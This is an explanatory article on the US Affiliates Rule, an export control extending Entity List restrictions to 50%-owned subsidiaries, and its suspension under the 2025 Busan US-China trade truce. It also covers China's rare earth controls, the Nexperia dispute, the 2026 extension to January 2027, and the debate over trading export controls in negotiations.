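# The suspension of the US Affiliates Rule after the 2025 Busan trade truce

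## The Affiliates Rule and the dispute it set off

The Affiliates Rule is a US export control regulation that extends the restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to the companies they own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put the rule into force on 29 September 2025 and suspended it for a year six weeks later. The suspension was part of a trade truce that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, under which China paused new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which leaves the rule in the regulations but without effect until then.

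### What the rule changed

The Entity List, the main BIS blacklist, dates from 1997, when the concern was nuclear proliferation. BIS has since widened it to include foreign parties that it has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sellers need a license to send a listed party the goods, software or technology that its entry covers. Where BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", a listing is in most cases effectively an export ban, according to *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove or amend an entry.

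Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones, unless BIS listed them by name. BIS called this the "legally distinct" standard. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), describes how a listed company could get around the restrictions by setting up a new firm abroad and buying through it. BIS then had to publish another rule to restrict that firm. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is a well-known example. BIS listed it in May 2019 and added dozens more of its affiliates in later rounds, yet some were still missing from the list when the Affiliates Rule came out, as The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reported.

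The rule replaced case-by-case listing with an ownership test. A foreign company falls under the restrictions if one or more listed parties together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. The test applies to parties on the Entity List, parties on the Military End-User List (another BIS list, of foreign parties with military ties), and people and companies under some of the Treasury Department's sanctions programs. Subsidiaries inside the United States are exempt.

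Suppose that two listed firms, A and B, own 30% and 25% of company C. Together they hold 55%, so a seller needs the same license for C as for its listed owners. If C owns 60% of company D, the restrictions reach D as well. The rule applies the 50% test separately at each link, and a company that meets it passes on the full restriction, even though multiplying the stakes along the chain would give A and B an interest of only 33% in D (0.55 × 0.60). In BIS's own example, stakes of 35% and 15% bring C to exactly 50%, and C owns half of D. D is therefore restricted, although A and B's interest in it is only 25%. If A and B face different license terms, the stricter ones apply to C, regardless of which firm holds the larger stake.

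If A, with its 30%, had been the only listed owner, C would have stayed outside the rule. BIS still told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a "red flag" that calls for more checks. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but did not know the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a license. Companies covered by the rule could ask the committee to exempt them by amending their owner's entry.

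BIS eased the rule's start for allied countries with a temporary general license, which sellers could use without applying. It let them keep shipping to a group of mostly allied countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, when an unlisted affiliate was party to the deal. It also covered joint ventures almost anywhere in the world between such affiliates and unlisted companies headquartered in the United States or those same countries. The rule's text gives two expiry dates for the license, 28 November and 1 December 2025.

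BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury, which has long treated a company as sanctioned when sanctioned parties own at least half of it. BIS reasoned that exporters already trace ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions and would find the same threshold easier to follow than a new one, though it also invited comments on whether to set it lower. It conceded that tracing owners takes more work than checking names against a list, and the extra work later became an argument for suspending the Affiliates Rule.

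The most frequently quoted estimate of the rule's reach comes from WireScreen (2025), a firm that sells data on Chinese companies. It estimated that the rule covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. WireScreen used its own corporate ownership data, as of 18 October 2025, to count the entities in which listed or sanctioned parties held at least half, alone or together. The total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. It also includes affiliates of parties on the military and sanctions lists, whereas the 1,300 covers only the Entity List, so the "more than fifteenfold" increase that the firm advertises compares counts with different scopes. Only about a third of the Entity List companies had an active subsidiary that met the ownership threshold.

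The order of magnitude is easier to accept than the exact number. Before the rule appeared, Kharon, another seller of compliance data, had estimated that a 50% test would cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, and that almost none of those subsidiaries had ever been on a government list. BIS expected little extra paperwork, and its separate estimates for the parts of the rule add up to about 260 additional license applications a year. These figures can all be right, and the number of restricted companies is a poor guide to the amount of trade at stake. Many affiliates presumably buy nothing that needs a license, and a seller who expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying.

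### From the rule to the tariff threat

BIS published the rule during a tariff truce. The two governments had lowered their tariffs in May 2025, extended that arrangement in August and held another round of talks in Madrid in mid-September. Beijing came away from these contacts believing that neither side would add new restrictions while the talks continued, and it regarded the Affiliates Rule as a breach of that understanding. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's export controls, condemned the rule at once. On 12 October it listed the rule among the measures Washington had taken since Madrid and said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

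US officials denied having broken any commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer blamed Beijing for the escalation. The joint statements of May and August gave the denial some support, since they dealt with tariffs and contained no American promise to freeze export controls. The Chinese charge rests on an alleged unwritten commitment, which outsiders cannot check.

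By then China had answered in kind. On 9 October it issued six notices, the October 2025 controls. Four of them set license requirements for goods, to start on 8 November:

- five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), on top of the seven that China had put under license in April 2025
- equipment and supplies for processing rare earths
- superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, which industry uses for cutting and grinding
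- certain lithium batteries and graphite anode materials, with the technology for making them

A fifth notice controlled the know-how for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets from them. The sixth went furthest because it applied to trade between other countries. From 1 December, a company anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese license to export listed products if Chinese rare earth materials made up 0.1% or more of their value, or if they were made with Chinese rare earth technology. MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications for military users. It would decide case by case on applications for advanced chips, the machines that make them, and artificial intelligence with potential military uses.

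The sixth notice also had an ownership clause. MOFCOM would in principle refuse licenses for companies on China's own export control and watch lists, and for subsidiaries and branches in which those companies held 50% or more, the same threshold as in the American rule. The clause looks like a direct reply to the Affiliates Rule, but the package as a whole probably was not. It came only ten days after the rule, most of them a Chinese national holiday, and six such technical notices would be hard to draft in that time. More likely, Beijing had the controls largely ready, and the rule prompted their release and perhaps influenced the wording of the ownership clause.

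Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, together with US export controls on "critical software". Neither took effect. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Bessent then said the tariff was no longer under consideration. The two presidents met in Busan four days later.

### Nexperia

Measures from both governments affected Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen that makes transistors and other simple chips carmakers use in large numbers. It produces silicon wafers mainly in Germany and the United Kingdom and has them cut, packaged and tested in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese company Wingtech has been its majority owner since 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule then automatically extended the restrictions to Nexperia, as Morgan Lewis' *Dutch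 and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) explains. The temporary license partly covered shipments to the European plants, but the Chinese plant was outside the group of allied countries.

On 30 September, one day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block decisions by Nexperia that could harm production or know-how in Europe. It transferred no ownership and left normal production alone, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament of 19 November, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Press reports that called the order a seizure therefore overstated it. A court, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, imposed harsher measures at the request of several Nexperia directors.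 It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator.

China retaliated on 4 October, eight days before the public learned of the Dutch order, by requiring licenses for everything that Nexperia's Chinese sites delivered. Licenses came slowly, customers ran short of chips, and some had to halt production.

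The timing suggests that the Affiliates Rule caused the Dutch intervention. In *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, an article for the trade magazine Bits&Chips, van Gerven (2025) stressed that the ministry acted exactly one day after it became clear that Nexperia would face the same curbs as Wingtech. US officials had also put pressure on the Dutch. At a meeting on 12 June 2025, they said "it is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced", according to minutes quoted by the court and reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) acknowledges that The Hague was looking for a way to get Nexperia exempted from the rule.

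Karremans has denied the connection. In written answers to two members of parliament (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*), the minister said that US authorities had played no part in the decision, that earlier talks with Washington had mainly concerned Dutch worries about the rule's harm to Nexperia, and that the order was a response to Zhang's conduct. The ministry accused Zhang of moving money, technology and production capacity to his own company outside the Nexperia group. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cites anonymous insiders who described a plan to ship machines out of the German and British plants and transfer patents to China, which fits the ministry's account.

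The official chronology also weakens the argument from timing. According to the timeline Karremans sent to parliament in December 2025 (Karremans, 2025, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*), the ministry received the first warnings about Zhang on 18 September, and he took the decision in principle on 25 September, four days before the rule came out. This is the minister's own account of a contested decision. The dates also do not rule out the possibility that the coming rule influenced him, because the Dutch had known since at least June that new US restrictions might be coming.

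There is better support for an indirect link. In February 2026, the court ordered a full investigation of the company. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", without internal consultation, and had stopped honoring agreements with the ministry. It adds that the minister's order played no role in the ruling. If the investigators confirm these indications, the approaching rule helped to cause the conduct that led the Dutch to act. The rule applied to Nexperia, and both the company and the ministry expected it, but there is no good evidence that Washington asked for the order of 30 September or that the rule's publication triggered it.

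The Busan deal still covered Nexperia's chips, with China committing to let exports from the company's Chinese plants resume. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November 2025, once licenses were being granted. The company did not recover as quickly. Its Chinese operations had broken away from the rest after the court's first measures, and in November 2026 Bits&Chips reported that Nexperia was suing Wingtech and Zhang for damages.

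## The Busan deal and how the two pauses work

The United States and China have not published a joint text of the Busan deal. Negotiators had settled most of it in Kuala Lumpur a few days before the presidents met, and Bessent said the two sides might exchange signatures as soon as the following week. Each government has instead given its own account, the White House in a fact sheet dated 1 November, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and China in a statement by a MOFCOM spokesperson. The accounts match on the main American concessions, but the White House claimed much more about China's concessions than MOFCOM confirmed.

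The deal affected two sets of American tariffs. In early 2025 Trump had imposed a 20% tariff over China's role in the fentanyl trade. In April he added a 34% "reciprocal" tariff, 24 percentage points of which were already on hold by the time of the deal. The dispute over port fees grew out of a US investigation of Chinese shipbuilding under Section 301, a law that lets the US retaliate against unfair trade practices. China had responded with fees on American ships.

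| Subject | White House account | MOFCOM account |
|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | Fentanyl tariff falls from 20% to 10%; 24 points of the reciprocal tariff stay on hold until 10 November 2026 | The same |
| Chinese tariffs | China suspends all retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | China makes "corresponding adjustments" |
| Affiliates Rule | One-year suspension from 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension |
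| October 2025 controls | Worldwide suspension, no end date given | One-year suspension while China refines its plans |
| Older mineral controls | China issues general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | No mention |
| Port fees | US suspends its measures for a year; China removes its retaliation | US suspends its measures for a year; China then does the same |
| Soybeans | China buys at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | More farm trade, no amounts |
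| Fentanyl | China stops shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly controls others worldwide | Cooperation, no details |
| Companies | Nexperia's Chinese plants resume deliveries; China ends its investigations of US chip companies | Agreement on "individual cases" |
| TikTok and investment | No mention | China will resolve TikTok issues with Washington; US makes "positive commitments" on investment |

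The American and Chinese accounts differ most on minerals that China had restricted before October 2025. The White House said China would issue general licenses, which would let exporters ship repeatedly without applying each time, and described this as the "de facto removal" of controls going back to 2023. MOFCOM made no such promise in its statement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also did not mention general licenses in the notices it issued over the following days.

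China's own tariff notices contradict the fact sheet. *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the two. Beijing ended the 10% and 15% duties it had placed on American farm goods in March 2025. But it kept a separate 10% tariff on all American imports, so US soybeans still cost Chinese buyers more than they had before that year's trade war.

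### One pause in return for the other

After the Busan meeting, Bessent openly described the central exchange in a Fox Business interview, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi meeting (analysis, transcripts, readouts, statements)*. Asked whether Washington was suspending the Affiliates Rule, he said yes, for a year, "in return for the suspension" of China's rare earth licensing. MOFCOM also linked the two pauses, putting them in a single point of its statement. The White House listed them separately, among a dozen or so other items.

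On the flight home, Trump told reporters that the rare earth problem was settled, that the deal ran for one year and that he expected the two sides to extend it routinely. He did not mention the rule.

In a commentary that Geopolitechs translated, Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar with close ties to official policy circles, took the pairing of the two pauses as a sign that Washington now seemed to regard the October 2025 controls as a response to the Affiliates Rule rather than an escalation. Bessent's interview does not support that reading, since he still described the controls as "China versus the world". The deal itself was closer to what Cui had suggested two weeks before Busan, which was that China might withdraw its 50% ownership clause and its claim over trade between other countries if both governments agreed not to use such rules. The two governments agreed to a weaker version, in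 which each kept its rule and postponed using it.

### The American pause

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the American pause through a new regulation, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension is legally a stay, which BIS divided into two phases. In the first, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, it suspended every change that the Affiliates Rule had made to the export regulations. In the second, which would start on 10 November 2026 and had no end date, all of those changes would return unless BIS issued another regulation to keep them suspended.

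The stay, like the rule, is not limited by country, so a concession negotiated with Beijing also suspended the rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted Russian or Iranian firms, though other US restrictions on those countries continued. BIS did not mention China or the Busan deal in the notice. Morrison Foerster's lawyers reported that many saw the decision as a break with past practice because it changed the timetable of a published BIS rule that was not specific to China as part of trade talks with a single government.

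BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 license applications over the year, close to the roughly 260 it had forecast when it issued the rule. At the agency's standard figure of 29.7 minutes per application, that comes to about 121 hours of paperwork across all exporters. The estimate excludes the time companies would have spent tracing owners and the sales they would have dropped rather than apply for a license.

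For exporters, the stay brought back the "legally distinct" standard. Take company C from the earlier example, in which the listed firms A and B together hold 55%. A seller could again supply C without an Entity List license, as long as BIS had not listed C by name. Some checks remained:

- The seller had to screen C itself against the lists.
- It had to find out whether A or B was taking part in the sale, for instance as buyer, middleman or final user, because a listed company's involvement still triggered the license requirement.
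- It could not go ahead if it knew that C would pass the goods on to A or B without the license they needed, and it had to look into any signs of this.
- It had to apply the Treasury's separate ownership test if A or B was under sanctions, along with any controls that depend on the product or its use, such as those on advanced chips.

The seller no longer had to determine exactly how much of C the listed firms owned, or apply for a license if it could not. Morrison Foerster still advised companies to spend the year building ownership checks into their screening, because the rule would return by default.

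### The Chinese pauses

China's main notice, the one-sentence *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), or Announcement No. 70, from MOFCOM and the customs administration, suspended all six notices of the October 2025 controls from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026. The four notices on goods were due to start on 8 November, so they never took effect, whereas the Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks before the US suspended it.

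This pause also applied to every country. Bessent said a suspension for the United States alone would have done no good, because Western and Asian supply chains are too closely integrated. MOFCOM did not say what would happen when the one-year pause ended, but it had only suspended the six notices, so they would presumably apply then. On 11 November 2025, MOFCOM called the American pause an important step and said the two countries would keep discussing what should come next, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

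A second pause concerned a December 2024 MOFCOM notice aimed only at the United States. Its first clause banned exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for American military purposes. Under the second, MOFCOM would in principle refuse licenses to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would review graphite exports more strictly. Gallium and germanium are used in chips and infrared optics, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants.

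MOFCOM suspended the second clause from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 and left the first in force. The German law firm GvW's *November 2025 Blog* (2025) explains that the notice also restricted re-exports, so a European company could not pass Chinese gallium on to any American customer, even a civilian one. The pause lifted that ban, but the company still could not sell any Chinese dual-use goods to the US military.

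MOFCOM left in place the April 2025 controls, which require a license to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and the alloys, compounds and magnets that contain them. Dysprosium and terbium matter most to industry because they help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. In 2026, exporting magnets containing dysprosium from China therefore still required a MOFCOM license, while exporting holmium, one of the five rare earths in the paused notices, did not. Pillsbury also listed controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium that stayed in place.

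China also eased its measures against individual American companies. MOFCOM permanently removed 15 companies from its export control list and suspended the measures against 16 others for a year. The suspension replaced a ban with a license requirement, so Chinese suppliers still had to apply before shipping dual-use goods to those 16 companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

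### The renewal to January 2027

The pauses held through a difficult year. The US Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, including those on China, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. The ruling undid much of the tariff bargain reached in Busan, but it did not affect the Affiliates Rule, because Trump had based the tariffs on an emergency powers law, while BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

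New restrictions continued in areas the deal did not cover. US agencies barred various foreign-made communications equipment and robots, and blocked imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labor in Xinjiang. On 5 August 2026, China responded with five measures, including tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States and sanctions on seven American companies. According to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing by the Japanese export control association CISTEC, MOFCOM accused Washington of seriously violating the consensus between the two presidents. MOFCOM had made a similar charge about the Affiliates Rule in 2025, but this time it left the pause on the October 2025 controls in place.

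Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At their first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to set up a trade board and an investment board. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed extending the truce, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026).

The extension came when Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Bessent announced it on the 23rd, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said they had met to see whether "a bigger deal" was possible, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but he did not promise one by January. He also said that China was keeping its soybean commitment for 2026 but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products. The new date put off any decision until well after the US midterm elections in November. Desrochers,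 Kine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi*, concluded that the summit had gained the White House little besides time.

Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November 2026, the last day of the original US suspension. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027 and gave no reason. In 2025 it had said that it would use the year to keep evaluating the national security and foreign policy interests at stake in unlisted affiliates, but it reported no findings. In both suspension notices it stated that it had not considered the public comments it had invited on the Affiliates Rule and would do so in "future, subsequent rulemakings". More than a year after the rule appeared, companies therefore did not know whether it would come back in its original form.

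MOFCOM announced its extension in a short statement without further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) lists matching notices from other Chinese authorities on tariffs and port fees. China's 10% tariff on American goods stayed in force. The State Council's tariff commission added that it was watching American plans to replace the overturned tariffs with new ones under Section 301, and might adjust China's tariffs in response. The US government also extended 178 exemptions from existing tariffs on Chinese goods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026).

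| Paused measure | Original end of pause | New end of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's measures against 16 US companies on its export control list | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

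The later date for gallium and the related materials does not appear to be an extra concession. That pause had always run 17 days longer than the one on the October 2025 controls, and on 24 November MOFCOM extended it by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If the truce collapses on 10 January, American buyers of these materials would have a little over two weeks before the old restrictions return, unless Beijing ends the pause early.

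Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The meeting was warm but produced little on trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding, a brief hug and new friction over American limits on AI chips, which BIS had tightened three days earlier with its remote access rule. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" but does not mention the truce or export controls. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the talks brought no tariff changes. The two governments had not yet finalized a September plan to cut tariffs on about $60 billion of goods.

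The next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in December, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort near Miami. Lenta.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had told Fox News that Xi would attend. By then, neither government had announced an extension of the main pauses beyond 10 January.

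## What the suspension cost and what it bought

By early December 2026, the suspension had lasted almost thirteen months, about nine times as long as the Affiliates Rule had been in force. American critics argued that the suspension weakened enforcement against blacklisted companies and showed Beijing that it could bargain over US export controls. Defenders answered that China's hold on rare earths had left Washington little choice. Trade data from 2026 make it possible to check part of that defense.

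### Enforcement

Right after the Busan meeting, former US officials told Reuters that the delay could make the rule ineffective even if it later returned. Nazak Nikakhtar, who worked at the Commerce Department during Trump's first term, said Chinese groups might use the year to reorganize their holdings to escape the rule. Saif Khan, who was a technology official on Joe Biden's National Security Council, said the delay could greatly reduce the security benefits that the rule's supporters wanted.

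Such a reorganization can be simple. In the earlier example, the listed firms A and B own 30% and 25% of company C. If B sells 6% of C to a friendly but unlisted buyer, the two firms together hold 49%, and C falls outside the rule even if the same people still run it. The rule took effect the day BIS released it, which left little time for such sales. The suspension gave companies a year to arrange them, and the extension has lengthened that to fourteen months.

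A sale like this would not remove every obstacle, because a significant minority stake is still a red flag for exporters under the rule. The incentive to restructure also varies, since most Entity List companies in WireScreen's data had no active subsidiary that the rule would cover. Nikakhtar and Khan made their predictions before anyone could have observed the effect of the pause.

The Nexperia case gives their argument some indirect support. The company's chief executive apparently changed course because he expected sanctions, but he is not accused of selling shares.

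Eight Democratic senators took up the restructuring argument in a letter to Trump dated 12 November 2025 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). The signers were Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto, Andy Kim, Ben Ray Luján, Jeff Merkley and Chris Van Hollen. They asked Trump to reinstate the rule and to stop using export controls as a bargaining chip, but set no deadline. They also complained that the abrupt reversal made planning harder for American companies trying to comply.

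The senators overstated what the suspension allowed. They wrote that some 20,000 Chinese affiliates could now receive controlled goods "without license requirements". A press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, adds that the deal suspended BIS's ability to enforce controls on key technologies, including advanced AI chips. But those chips need a license for China because of what they are, whoever owns the buyer. The suspension mattered most for more ordinary goods, such as common electronic parts and laboratory equipment, which often need a license only because the buyer is on a list.

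Dan Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer, doubted that business with the affiliates would resume as before. He told Reuters that American companies now knew more about who owned their customers and might stay wary of a rule that could return. *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' advice to clients, also warns that BIS could reactivate the rule with little notice, and recommends protective clauses in contracts. This caution probably restrains large exporters with compliance departments. It is unlikely to stop a small distributor that is already willing to supply a front company, and the rule was meant to catch that kind of trade.

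BIS can also still list subsidiaries by name, as it has done with at least 149 Huawei subsidiaries, by the senators' count. That can cover the most important affiliates, but it is the slow method the Affiliates Rule was supposed to replace.

Washington could have limited the damage by temporarily exempting China and keeping the rule for everyone else, a possibility raised in Winston & Strawn's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Starting Nov 10*. BIS instead suspended the rule for all countries, apparently without getting anything extra from Beijing in return.

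### Export controls as a "tradable item"

The best-known criticism came from Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush. It appears in Visit in Rajasthan's *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*, a repost of a New York Times article. Padilla recalled that when Chinese officials asked for relief from export controls, American negotiators routinely replied that this was a national security issue they would not discuss in trade talks. After Busan, he said, export controls were "a tradable item in the relationship", and the administration had "discarded decades of precedent".

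Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Celebrating the Arsonist* (2025) that governments had traditionally kept export controls separate from trade negotiations because they meant to use the controls sparingly, for security rather than commercial reasons. Brett Fetterly, a former adviser to the Republican senator Ben Sasse, told the Times that Beijing had achieved its long-term goal of linking the two.

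The tradition Padilla described was real, but it only ruled out exchanging security measures for commercial ones. In 1994, for example, the Clinton administration exchanged one security measure for another when it agreed to lift sanctions that blocked satellite exports to China in return for Beijing's promise to limit its missile exports. Trump had already departed from the tradition twice.

The first departure concerned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018, BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea and made false statements to the US government. ZTE depended on American chips and soon halted its main operations. In May, Trump said he and Xi were working to get the company back into business, and he linked the reprieve to the larger trade deal being negotiated. BIS lifted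 the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its leadership and accepted outside compliance monitors.

Schumer and Van Hollen, who later signed the 2025 letter, joined the Republican Tom Cotton in trying to restore the ZTE ban. The Senate passed their proposal as part of a defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The 2025 letter states that "prior Presidents" refused to negotiate away national security controls, which leaves out Trump's own first term.

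The London deal of June 2025 is a closer precedent for Busan than the ZTE ban, which penalized a single company that paid heavily to end it. China had imposed its April controls and, in Washington's view, was issuing licenses more slowly than it had promised at talks in Geneva in May. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese magnet shipments to Germany fell by half between March and April.

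The United States had already lifted an export control in exchange for rare earths almost four months before Busan. In late May, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the leading suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licenses to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out the circuits on a chip, and Chinese firms had few good substitutes. At the London talks, China agreed to approve more rare earth exports, and BIS withdrew the software restrictions in early July.

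The software restrictions lasted about five weeks, however, and they look like retaliation that Washington was ready from the start to withdraw. BIS had presented the Affiliates Rule as a fix for a long-standing gap. Padilla supported it for that reason, saying that a blacklist that leaves out majority-owned subsidiaries makes little sense. People who spoke to the Times said that the Commerce Department had described the rule to the rest of the administration as closing a loophole, and that its impact surprised officials at the Treasury and elsewhere. If that account is right, nobody had designed the rule as a bargaining chip, but the administration used it as one a month later.

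Padilla was therefore right that policy had changed, but the change began before Busan. Since Busan, the return of a published regulation of general scope has also depended on periodic talks with one foreign government. Squire Patton Boggs noticed in November 2025 that BIS had left room for an extension, and took this as a sign that the rule might remain a negotiating tool. The extension a year later fits that reading.

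The precedent may also affect how Beijing responds to the next American restriction. CFR's *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock* (2025) argues that China has probably learned to answer punitive US measures with stronger retaliation. The 2025 deals gave China reason to draw that lesson. The United States reduced tariffs in Geneva, also withdrew the software restrictions in London, and suspended the Affiliates Rule in Busan, each time at least partly to secure rare earth supplies.

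Several of these critics, including Nikakhtar, Padilla and Fetterly, had Republican backgrounds, but none held office. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had not commented on the suspension by November 2025, when Squire Patton Boggs published its alert. He and three other Republican committee chairmen had recently urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate specific companies under separate powers over foreign technology in the US market.

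A year later, and a week after BIS extended the suspension, Moolenaar praised the new remote access rule on AI chips as proof that America was serious about closing export control loopholes. His statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), did not mention the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had also written to close a loophole.

### Rare earths and the price of the truce

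The case for the suspension starts with how much damage China could do. Bessent had called its restrictions "a bazooka at the supply chains" of the free world, and some manufacturers had already stopped production lines because they lacked magnets. The October 2025 controls would have gone further. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called them China's strictest yet and warned that they put American weapons and chip production at risk. Some analysts told the Times that the administration may have had little choice but to make concessions.

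Froman compared praise for the deal to congratulating an arsonist for calling the fire department. He wrote that both governments had threatened steps that would have wrecked the relationship and then drew back, so they ended up roughly where they had started on most issues. CFR's other analysis was harsher and concluded that Xi had obtained a tariff cut and the suspension "without giving up anything meaningful in return".

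Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. In late October 2025, China's new controls were days or weeks from taking effect, and the United States could avoid them by suspending a rule that was a month old. That was probably a reasonable trade at that point. But avoiding the October controls gave the United States no more access to rare earths than it had in mid-September, before either measure existed, and the April 2025 controls were still in place. Froman's argument is strong as a judgment on the whole episode, but it does not show that refusing the exchange in Busan would have been better.

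American business groups welcomed the suspension itself. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, called the two pauses "especially welcome news". Some technology executives and lobbyists had described the ownership checks as onerous or even impossible, and Winston & Strawn expected them to be costly and slow. The relief was only partial, because companies still had to prepare for the rule's return. In early December 2026, a company deciding whether to keep paying for ownership checks did not know whether it would need them in five weeks.

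#### What China delivered

China kept the parts of the bargain that were easiest to check. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, found in May that Beijing had generally kept commitments such as suspending rules and buying American products. It added that either side could reverse every step it had taken, but thought the deadlines in late 2026 gave both governments a reason to behave consistently.

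Deliveries of rare earths are harder to judge, and the figures differ widely by product. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reported that China exported a record number of rare earth magnets in the first half of 2026 but held back supplies to the United States. The United States received 512 tonnes in August, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), eleven times the low of 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, when the April 2025 controls had sharply reduced trade.

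But it was 13% less than in August 2025, two months before the Busan deal. Most of the recovery in magnet exports therefore came before Busan, after the London deal, and by this measure the suspension did not increase supply. Capital Economics, a research firm, said China seemed willing to test the limits of the truce by approving licenses more slowly. The August figures alone do not show that Beijing was singling out the United States, since exports to Japan fell by 17% and those to Germany by 22%.

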